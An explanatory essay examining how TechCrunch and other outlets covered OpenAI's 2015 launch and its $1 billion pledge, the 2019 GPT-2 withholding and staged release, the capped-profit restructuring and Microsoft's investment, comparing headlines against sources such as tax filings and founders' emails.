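# TechCrunch's coverage of early OpenAI, 2015–2019

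## TechCrunch and the launch of OpenAI in December 2015

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it held back the full version of a language model (a program that writes text), set up a company that could take investors' money, and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. TechCrunch, a technology and start-up news site, covered all four events. OpenAI had no consumer product in those years, so most people outside the field knew it only through its announcements and news reports based on them.

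Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded TechCrunch in 2005. AOL bought the site in 2010, and the telephone company Verizon bought AOL in 2015. Verizon owned TechCrunch for the rest of the decade. In 2017 it placed the site under a subsidiary called Oath, which it renamed Verizon Media in January 2019. TechCrunch covers start-ups and their investors. It runs the Disrupt conference, where founders pitch to panels of judges, and until September 2015 it ran Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their funding rounds.

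OpenAI had nothing to sell, but its founders came from the industry TechCrunch usually covered. Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives young companies money and advice. Elon Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. TechCrunch's closeness to that industry had caused it trouble in 2011, when critics objected that Arrington held investments in companies the site covered, and he left. That dispute is not evidence of how TechCrunch later treated OpenAI.

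Bibliographies record the four reports under these dates and headlines:

- 11 December 2015: "Artificial Intelligence Nonprofit OpenAI Launches With Backing From Elon Musk And Sam Altman"
- 17 February 2019: "OpenAI built a text generator so good, it's considered too dangerous to release"
- 11 March 2019: "OpenAI shifts from nonprofit to 'capped-profit' to attract capital"
- 22 July 2019: "Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI in new multiyear partnership"

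The articles themselves were unavailable, so judgements about TechCrunch rest on these headlines and on what independent writers have reported about its work.

### Telling a credulous report from a sceptical one

A report's framing is what it puts first, whose words it uses and what it leaves out. A credulous journalist repeats an organisation's claims about itself without testing them or giving another view, while a sceptical one checks them against evidence, earlier promises or outside critics. Some articles about OpenAI's launch were credulous about money and sceptical about technology.

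*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, provides a more detailed checklist. They read more than 50 news articles about AI and listed the recurring faults. One is hyperbole, which they define as calling a system revolutionary or groundbreaking without concrete evidence of how well it performs. Another is treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties, so that all or nearly all the people quoted are those who built the system. A closely related fault is repeating terms from a company's publicity instead of describing how the product works.

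Their main example is a 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, an educational software product. They counted 19 problems in the article, which got almost all of its sourcing from the company and borrowed freely from the company's publicity. Bakpax shut down in May 2022.

Playing down limitations can be harder to spot, because the article may well mention them, but too far down. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a CNN report, also from 2019, that led with the news that AI might match medical specialists at diagnosis. The study it covered found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, which an expert quoted at the end of the report called the real message.

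TechCrunch was among the five outlets in the sample, with the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times* and VentureBeat, but its inclusion does not show how it covered OpenAI. The checklist also needs some adapting because it was written for reports about AI tools, and in December 2015 OpenAI had no tool to show, only claims about its motives, openness and money. For these claims, reusing publicity terms means adopting the mission statement as a description, and the limitation most likely to be overlooked is a half-sentence about spending.

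### The announcement of 11 December

OpenAI introduced itself on a Friday, in a blog post by Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher recruited from Google as research director (OpenAI, 2015). Its stated goal was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The commitment to openness was weaker than the organisation's name might suggest. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged", but not required, to publish their work, and OpenAI would share its patents, "if any", with the world.

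The post named nine funders. Six were people: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Y Combinator partner Jessica Livingston, and the investor Peter Thiel. The other three were Amazon's cloud-computing arm, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a research organisation attached to Y Combinator. OpenAI wrote that these funders "have committed $1 billion" in total, and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

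The $1 billion was the total that the nine funders had promised to give later, not money OpenAI had received. When it announced the figure, OpenAI also warned that it would spend little of the money soon. It did not disclose how much each funder had promised, when the money was due, or whether anyone was legally bound to pay.

### From "committed" to "donated"

Much of that care was missing from *Fortune*'s report the same evening. In *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, Higginbotham (2015) wrote that technology giants had banded together "to invest $1 billion". "Invest" fits poorly here, because an investor normally expects a return and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. Further down, Higginbotham repeated the warning about spending, but described the spending as a fraction of "the $1 billion donated", which implies that the money had already been handed over.

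SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) went furthest, presenting the promised money as spending in its headline and reporting that OpenAI launched "with $1 billion in donations" from five individuals. It left Amazon, Infosys, YC Research and Brockman off the list of donors. It also omitted the warning that OpenAI would spend little of the money soon, the one fact that would have made a reader doubt the headline.

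Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* had the most guarded wording. It said the founders "claim to have garnered a billion dollars" and added "so they say" to the group's promise to keep AI open. It also kept the warning about spending. Yet "garnered" suggests money in hand, and a few paragraphs later the article referred to "their billion dollar seed" without qualification. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* called OpenAI "a billion-dollar nonprofit" and didn't mention promises or timing. The writer's doubts were about the technology. After a week at the field's big technical conference in Montreal, the writer thought much more would be needed for even "toddler-like levels of intelligence".

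Some outlets accurately described the $1 billion as pledged. A news report of 12 December was headlined *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), and a Quartz article republished by the World Economic Forum as *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015) said the backers "have pledged $1 billion". The Next Web instead wrote of "nearly $1 billion in funding", although nothing in the announcement explains the "nearly".

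TechCrunch's headline avoided the problem by leaving out the sum. It accurately called OpenAI a nonprofit, without the drama of the Verge's headline that day, in which Musk and partners were out "to Stop AI from Ruining the World". The word "backing" presents Musk and Altman as well-known supporters, though they were co-chairs as well as donors. That is a mild fault, if it is one, and the article may have explained their roles in its first line. The headline is too plain to show whether the report was credulous or sceptical.

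Reports exaggerated OpenAI's promises as well as its funding. Higginbotham wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available, but OpenAI had promised only to encourage publication. Altman was partly to blame for this kind of exaggeration. In an interview that the technology journalist Steven Levy published on the day of the launch, Altman said that OpenAI would be "freely owned by the world" and "open source and usable by everyone".

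Merchant (2024) quotes that interview in *AI Generated Business*, a critical history of OpenAI's business model for the AI Now Institute, while criticizing press coverage of the launch. Journalists took their cues from the announcement and interviews with the founders and described the project as "a heroic, even utopian, effort", and Merchant finds it remarkable how little they questioned Musk's or Altman's motives. Merchant argues that OpenAI served a business purpose from the start, by hampering Google and drawing talented researchers away from it. This is an inference about motives, and Merchant grants that many of those involved clearly believed in the risks of AI.

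The headlines Merchant cites support the complaint about tone, but they are a selection, and none is from TechCrunch. Higginbotham's *Fortune* article, which reported a pledge as a donation, did include another view on who should steer AI. After welcoming the new organisation, Higginbotham asked why nobody from outside the technology world was taking part, and suggested people from Washington and activists who thought algorithms had already treated their communities unfairly. An update pointed readers to the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which launched in London on the same day and intended to include lawyers and philosophers among its members.

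The text of OpenAI's launch announcement has changed since it was published. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it in full on launch day. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review and Popular Science quoted the same words. OpenAI's website now has only "as possible", as does SiliconANGLE's article of 13 December. OpenAI seems to have dropped "safely" within two days, so the early quotations are accurate even though they differ from the current page.

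### What the founders wrote to each other

The founders' emails from the weeks before the launch show how much thought they gave to how the announcement would look from outside. The emails became public years later, through OpenAI's own posts and a lawsuit Musk brought in 2024. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

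On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the blog post and explained that it should appeal mainly to researchers, whom OpenAI wanted to hire. Musk preferred to aim it more at the general public, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", and suggested a longer, more technical version for recruits. On 8 December Musk wrote to Altman that the opening summary had to be right, since it would be "what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes".

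The forecast was accurate. *Fortune*, MIT Technology Review, Popular Science and SiliconANGLE all quoted the opening summary, and three of them included the phrase about financial return. Musk also told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Journalists who treated the post as a plain statement of purpose were in effect reprinting a recruitment advertisement, although its writers may have been sincere.

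The $1 billion figure has a similar history. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, according to the post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). In the email of 22 November, Musk called for a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and suggested saying that they were starting with a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he added, and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

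The tenfold increase can be read as publicity, since the smaller number was rejected for how it would sound. But Musk, who was very rich, also guaranteed the difference in writing, which made "committed" defensible. OpenAI's published sentence, "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," fits the email less well because it sounds like the sum of nine separate pledges. The email describes a round figure with one guarantor, and Musk's offer would hardly have been necessary if the other eight had pledged anywhere near the total.

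The nonprofit structure was also less settled than the launch announcement suggested. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we believe the goal and the structure are right". Three weeks earlier, on 20 November, Musk had told Altman that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI published that message in a later post as part of its case against Musk.

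### What the donors gave

American nonprofits report their income to the tax authorities each year, and the news organisation ProPublica publishes the figures. Its record for OpenAI, *Openai Inc*, begins with 2016.

| Year | Contributions received | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
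| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million |

Contributions over the six years totaled $133.2 million, a little over 13% of the announced billion. OpenAI has said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which is consistent with that total. It published those numbers during a legal fight with Musk and had reason to make his share look small, but the filings support the total. TechStory reported that, according to the filings, YC Research, one of the nine backers named in 2015, never gave anything.

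The warning about spending proved much more accurate than the headline figure. The nonprofit spent about $91 million from 2016 to 2018, before the 2019 restructuring moved most of its work elsewhere. It is debatable whether 9% of the headline figure counts as "a tiny fraction", but readers who noticed the warning would have had roughly the right idea of OpenAI's size. SiliconANGLE's readers didn't see the warning and would have been wrong by a factor of about ten.

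In April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on whether his contribution had come anywhere near $1 billion. Musk answered under oath, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." He also claimed credit for ideas and reputation, and said that trust in the team had begun to fade around 2017. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), which reported the exchange, wrongly stated that OpenAI had said in 2015 that Musk was committed to donating as much as $1 billion. OpenAI had credited that sum to all nine funders together, and Musk's personal guarantee was in a private email.

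### What a reporter could have found on the day

Reporters did not have access to the emails or the tax filings on 11 December 2015. They also had little time, because anyone without an early copy of the announcement was summarising a document that had only just appeared. Altman had told Musk that the news would go out at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time, and *Fortune*'s article is time-stamped less than two hours later. *Popular Science* published within moments of the announcement and marked its story as still developing.

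Even so, reporters could have done some of the checking with only OpenAI's post. It said that funders had "committed" $1 billion and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, and accurate coverage needed to include both points. Comparing the post with Levy's interview with Altman would have shown that the co-chair was promising open source to everyone, while the organisation was promising to encourage researchers to publish and to share its patents, "if any". It was also publicly known that one of the donors, YC Research, belonged to the firm Altman ran. The Quartz article noted that Musk had earlier committed $10 million to another AI nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute. Reporters should have asked about a pledge a hundred times that size, even if it was split nine ways.

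Altman was available to reporters and talked to Levy and to Quartz. Reporters could also have asked Amazon and Infosys, both large public companies, how much they had promised. Even a refusal to answer would have been worth reporting. Another obvious question was why an organisation that expected to spend so little needed to announce a billion dollars. Musk's email about Google and Facebook gives much of the answer. Altman might not have volunteered it, but reporters needed no documents or expertise in AI to ask.

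TechCrunch did not investigate OpenAI's early funding until 2023. Musk had by then posted that the first $100 million had come from him, and later told the broadcaster CNBC that the figure was more like $50 million. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, TechCrunch examined filings with the tax authorities and a state regulator and could definitively trace only about $15 million to Musk. That is less than half of what Musk later swore to. Both figures could be right, since TechCrunch also found that the source of much of OpenAI's funding remained unclear, and donations don't always appear under the donor's name. This was sceptical reporting by the definition used here, because it tested a famous donor's claim about himself against public records. The earliest of those records covered 2016, so nobody could have written the same article at the launch.

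## GPT-2 and the headline "too dangerous to release", February 2019

On Thursday 14 February 2019, a little over three years after promising to encourage its researchers to publish, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it would not publish in full. Given some text, GPT-2 predicts the next word, adds it and predicts again, until it has written a passage. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) says that the model was trained on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of "karma", which it took as a sign that somebody had found them worth reading.

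The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The method had hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from the extra size and data. In one published example, a person wrote two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story as a news report that included a biologist called Dr Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz.

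OpenAI released a technical paper, code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth the size. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It said it was concerned about people using large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the possible misuses. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months.

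### The headline, phrase by phrase

On Sunday 17 February, TechCrunch ran the headline "OpenAI built a text generator so good, it's considered too dangerous to release", which the bibliographer Charles W. Bailey Jr. recorded. The first part, that OpenAI built a text generator, is accurate.

The headline's "so good" is not attributed to anyone. OpenAI's own post had similar praise for GPT-2, describing samples "of unprecedented quality" that "feel close to human quality". But the post also warned that a good sample took a few tries, that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit the model wrote something reasonable only about half the time, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can predict a word from a long passage, GPT-2 was right 63% of the time, above the previous record of 59% but below people's scores of above 95%.

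Outside experts disagreed about how good GPT-2 was. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar "too dangerous to release" headline "overwrought", yet found GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike". In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), in the AI magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang pointed out that the unicorns in one GPT-2 sample have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next, and that a nonsensical prompt makes nonsense in the output harder to notice. Zhang first judged the unselected samples much worse than the published ones, but had looked at the wrong set and later corrected the article. The right samples were much closer in quality to the published ones.

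The phrase "so good, it's considered too dangerous" also presents the quality of this one program as the source of the danger, whereas OpenAI had written about large language models in general and the falling cost of fake content. One researcher mocked the supposed link between quality and danger on Twitter, writing "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

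"Considered" leaves out who held the view. It was OpenAI, but a reader could easily take it for the general view of experts, many of whom disagreed. The word keeps the headline from stating the danger as a fact, but it still overstates what OpenAI believed. Tristan Greene of The Next Web reported that OpenAI wasn't completely sure this model was safe, but had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous.

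The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's post, and the headline does not mention that a smaller version was already public. Omitting "yet" is more defensible, because in February OpenAI had set a date only for another discussion, so a journalist had no grounds for promising readers that the full model was coming. A headline like "OpenAI withholds full text generator, citing fear of misuse" would have been shorter and accurate, but it would have drawn fewer clicks.

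### How other outlets put it

The Guardian's headline, *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators* (Hern, 2019), had both of the qualifications that TechCrunch's lacked. It presented the danger as uncertain and attributed the warning to the system's creators. The next day, Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, kept "may be" and put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks. Wired's headline, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", had neither qualification. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, noted that headline in a critical post on the blog Approximately Correct. TechCrunch's wording falls between Wired's and the Guardian's.

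The BBC used quotation marks less carefully. Lee's headline, *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (2019), applied "malicious" to the program, but OpenAI had used the word about people who might misuse it. The article itself was sharper. Lee observed near the top that fearing mass-produced fake news also meant admitting that the system's output was unreliable. Two other outlets left the release decision out of their headlines. The Verge's *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019) led with what the model could do, and Knight's *An AI that Writes Convincing Prose Risks Mass-Producing Fake News* (2019) led with the possible harm.

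The Guardian used "so good" before TechCrunch did. Its article, in the extract that Slashdot reproduced, reported that OpenAI "says" its model "is so good and the risk of malicious use so high" that the company was breaking with its usual practice. Two days later Colgrass (2019), in *This Technology Is Too Good —and Scary—to Be Released*, retold the story for the news digest Newser, crediting the Guardian. The first sentence attributed the claim to the system's makers, but the headline did not. TechCrunch's headline, published the next day, also omitted the attribution. That order doesn't prove that TechCrunch copied anyone, but it shows how easily the attribution of a company's opinion of its own product can be dropped as one outlet follows another.

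### The embargo and the critics

OpenAI arranged for many of the first reports to appear together on 14 February. Greene explained that OpenAI had emailed details to selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, added that a small number of journalists had used the full model before the announcement. Researchers resented this because most of them had no access.

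TechCrunch published its article three days after the embargo lifted, so the embargo does not show that it had early access. It may have worked entirely from OpenAI's post and other outlets' reports. By Sunday, it could also have drawn on the first objections to the announcement and on the replies of OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, who had been answering critics on Twitter since at least Friday. We cannot tell from the headline whether the article used any of this material.

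Greene blamed both OpenAI and journalists. OpenAI had "manipulated the press", intentionally or not, by putting news of one model and an argument about the ethics of publishing into the same email. Journalists had then given their articles headlines that were worse than the reporting, most of which Greene thought "quite deep". Greene's preferred headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator", understates the story. The decision to withhold was news because a leading laboratory was departing from its field's habit of sharing.

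Lipton blamed the way technology news is produced. He argued that readers want AI stories whether or not anything important has happened, and that reporters have to produce more articles than they can research. Laboratory blogs give them "a just-reliable-enough source of stories", which lets the laboratories set the terms of coverage, and other outlets then paraphrase the first reports. Lipton described GPT-2 as good but ordinary work that any of dozens of strong groups might produce within a month or two. A reader who had once published in the field replied that progress which looks routine to specialists can be stunning to everyone else. That is a fair defence of the decision to cover GPT-2, but it doesn't justify the wording of the headline.

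Of the critics, Ben Dickson dealt with TechCrunch most directly. In TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown*, he quoted its headline, without naming the site, as one of many that emphasized the withheld release over the technology. He mainly argued that a shortage of text had never held back fake news. Macedonian teenagers had caused trouble around the 2016 US election with poor English and stories stitched together from other websites, because their sites looked trustworthy. Flooding social media would take thousands of convincing accounts and internet addresses, which GPT-2 could not supply. The argument is weaker for fake product reviews, which depend more on plausible text, and OpenAI had said it could adapt GPT-2 to write those. Dickson declined to accuse OpenAI of manufacturing hype, partly because it was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, though within a month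 OpenAI had set up a company to raise money from investors.

The EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. It objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers but offered only a bullet-point list of them, and had kept out the academics who could have checked. As a result, it wrote, "it's hard to say just how advanced or scary OpenAI's model really is". This seems to me the most useful criticism for judging the headlines, because it also applies to the confident sceptics. Greene wrote that the system was "clearly" not too dangerous, but neither Greene nor TechCrunch could test whether it was.

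### The case for caution

Zhang's article in The Gradient argued that OpenAI should release the model because tools of deception lose their power once everyone knows about them, as Photoshop had. The magazine also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), in which Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued that GPT-2 could make online conversation "a much worse place" without ever writing a convincing long article, because short, varied comments would be enough to fake public support for a cause. During the American dispute over net neutrality, people had noticed the fake comments sent to the regulator because so many followed the same template, but a language model could word each one differently.

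Zelikman also disputed the claim that GPT-2 was a trivial advance. GPT-2 improved the record perplexity on the LAMBADA benchmark from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. Perplexity is roughly the number of words that remain plausible to a model when it predicts the next one. The gain in accuracy was much smaller, at four points, so GPT-2 can look remarkable or routine depending on which figure a writer cites.

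Yet Zelikman expected somebody to put a copy online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and saw holding GPT-2 back mainly as practice. Researchers and lawmakers could work out rules on a modestly powerful model before a more dangerous one arrived. Zelikman supported the decision to withhold GPT-2, but called it "a good toy example, with real implications", a much milder description than the headline's "too dangerous to release".

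### What happened when OpenAI released it

In May 2019 OpenAI began to describe its approach as staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse after each. It published the last one in November, nine months after the announcement. By then it was referring to its "original staged release plan", but the February post contains no such plan. The sizes below are OpenAI's corrected figures. It first listed the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

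| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | none given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers that OpenAI published in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Doubling the model from the August size to the full size raised its credibility score by only 0.19 points, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full version. The smallest model has no score, so the survey can't show how much more convincing the withheld version was than the one released in February.

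GPT-2's text was convincing enough to cause concern. In a Cornell study that OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles the readers saw, as a propagandist would. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

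Detecting such text was harder than producing it. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It released the detector anyway, and admitted that doing so would also help people trying to evade detection.

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that it could not know of every threat. Its full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), linked what talk of misuse there was to the media attention GPT-2 had received, so the headlines may have given some people the idea. For most of the nine months since February, the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, so the lack of misuse is weaker evidence about the full one. But two graduate students at Brown University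 had put a rough equivalent of the full model online in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

This evidence supports the Guardian's "may be" better than TechCrunch's "considered". OpenAI had good reason to investigate a possible danger but had not established one. The eventual release does not prove that the model was harmless in February, because a senior employee later admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Some journalists were slow to take in the results. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, but it still opened by calling the model "so good at generating fake news" that OpenAI had decided not to release it.

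### What the publicity did

That employee's admission is in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which is based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. The employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of possible misuse, but that the decision was "also a symbolic thing", meant to change how the field published its work. The worry inside OpenAI seems to have been real. People who heard about the model in 2018 had urged staff not to release it before that November's midterm elections. But Cameron also recalled reading a Google blog post in January 2019 that listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system, and concluding, "We should try and frame this." Cameron was speaking in hindsight and may have made the strategy sound tidier than it was. Still, OpenAI had set out to shape how people discussed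 text generators, and a headline that repeated its alarm without naming OpenAI helped it do so.

Shevlane judges staged release a partial success. It delayed malicious people's ability to download something comparable to the full model by about four to seven months. In June 2020 OpenAI controlled access more tightly with GPT-3, a successor more than 100 times larger. Shevlane describes how people could use it only remotely, so OpenAI could monitor their use and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

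The alarm over GPT-2 both helped and hurt the effort to keep similar models from being released. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI, built a much larger model in 2019 and kept it private, according to Cameron, to avoid bad publicity. But Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, told Shevlane that OpenAI had "made GPT-2 a myth", which made copying it more attractive to someone with a hacker's temperament. Leahy spent some 200 hours on an attempt and announced plans to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and a researcher at another institute. The copy was much weaker than the original.

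The Brown students went ahead, using free computing time from Google. One of them told Shevlane that the Google team had been happy to help but wanted them to release the model quietly, and did not want to read in the press that Google was "giving out lots of dangerous compute".

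## The capped-profit company and Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019

On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI revealed that most of its staff now worked for a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to need "billions of dollars" for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

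### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, that could offer investors a return and give employees a stake. The original nonprofit controlled it. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company and wrote that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission.

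OpenAI capped the first round of investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In *Profit or Purpose* (2025), an episode of the economics podcast Capitalisn't, the journalist Bethany McLean calculated that someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If it earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

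The cap on returns of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round, though people often describe it as the limit for everyone. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected to agree on lower multiples later, as the risk of investing fell.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake at one time, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Investors and employees agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns. Reid Hoffman sat on the board and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether a foundation's investment counted as a board member's own stake.

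OpenAI also said it was "hopeful" that the structure would last until it had completed its mission, but that it might update its "implementation as the world changes".

### Did the cap limit anything?

The case for OpenAI LP depends on how soon one expects AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a blog post drafted the day after the announcement, Irpan (2020) argued that the restructuring made sense for anyone who thought large amounts of computing power might produce AGI fairly soon. OpenAI would need investors' money to have any influence over the technology, and the profit cap and the board's powers were meant to protect the mission while it raised that money. Irpan thought that most critics understood this argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it.

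Irpan also recorded a more practical worry that OpenAI, having changed its structure once, could do so again and raise the limit from 100 to 1,000.

Others objected that the cap was too high to matter. McLean laughed at having to say "at most" before "$1 billion", and her podcast co-host, the economist Luigi Zingales, called a hundredfold gain "almost infinite return". Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, recalled initially thinking that the nonprofit "was never going to get any money".

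This objection holds for ordinary success. An investor whose stake has grown fiftyfold has the same reason to want more profit as a shareholder in any other company. But OpenAI designed the cap for a case in which AGI would produce "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. The cap would then determine who owned most of that value. Before that point, it would do almost nothing to restrain the company, which was the board's responsibility.

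The board had less power in practice than on paper. It fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but most employees threatened to leave, and Altman soon returned under a largely new board. McLean concluded that the old board had been "toothless".

### TechCrunch's headline on the change

TechCrunch reported the restructuring on the day of the announcement, under the headline "OpenAI shifts from nonprofit to 'capped-profit' to attract capital". The quotation marks around "capped-profit" separate OpenAI's new term from TechCrunch's own words, which its GPT-2 headline had failed to do three weeks earlier. OpenAI had written that it wanted to raise more capital "while still serving our mission". TechCrunch gave raising capital as the motive and left out the claim about the mission, which was harder to check.

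"Shifts from nonprofit" simplifies what happened, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled the new company. But OpenAI had encouraged that reading by announcing that "OpenAI" would from then on mean the company, and that it would call the nonprofit "OpenAI Nonprofit".

Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for people who work in charities, was far more hostile. It called the new company a "chimerical entity" that had switched sectors "willy-nilly", and put scornful quotation marks around "only" when it reported that investors could earn up to 100 times their money. It suggested calling the practice of letting some board members hold stakes "partial inurement". Inurement is the legal term for insiders profiting from a charity's funds.

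TechCrunch's tone was more sceptical than its reporting. The article relied mainly on OpenAI's announcement, quoted no outside expert on the restructuring, and did not mention OpenAI's founding promise about financial return. Comparing that promise with the new profit cap would have supported the article's scepticism better than its jokes did.

TechCrunch's headline was drier and at least as accurate, but it doesn't indicate how probing the article was. The same headline could have introduced an article that questioned the hundredfold cap or one that never mentioned it. The quotation marks in the headline are also ambiguous, since editors use them for unfamiliar terms as well as doubtful ones.

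### "We have no idea"

That spring Connie Loizos, a TechCrunch editor, asked Altman how the new company would make money. Merchant describes the exchange, which took place at a live event for StrictlyVC, a publication about venture capital. A video of it is dated 18 May 2019. Loizos called OpenAI "so amorphous" but pointed out that it was a business, and asked whether it would license its technology or adapt algorithms for paying clients.

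Altman replied, "The honest answer is that we have no idea." OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no current plans to. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman admitted that this sounded like an episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, but insisted that he sincerely believed it.

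Merchant thinks Altman was being honest, and that investors might have accepted such an answer because interest rates had been low for years and they had grown used to backing ambitious start-ups without sound business plans. The answer was also less surprising than the laughter suggests, since OpenAI had written in March that it hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Loizos got Altman to say this more plainly.

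Loizos was speaking for StrictlyVC, a separate publication. In *About Connie*, Loizos writes of founding it in late 2013 and of its sale in September 2023 to Yahoo, by then TechCrunch's parent company. The Milken Institute's *Connie Loizos*, a short biography, lists Loizos as TechCrunch's Silicon Valley editor. me.sh's *Connie Loizos* adds that this job lasted more than eight years before a promotion to editor-in-chief in September 2023. That would include May 2019, although me.sh is a minor profile site and weak evidence for the dates. The interview therefore shows that someone senior at TechCrunch saw the gap in OpenAI's plans, but not that TechCrunch's own articles pointed it out.

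### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

About two months later, on 22 July 2019, OpenAI partly answered Loizos's question by announcing that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and that OpenAI intended to license some of its technology. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Neither company disclosed when their talks began, so it is unclear whether Altman already had licensing in mind in May.

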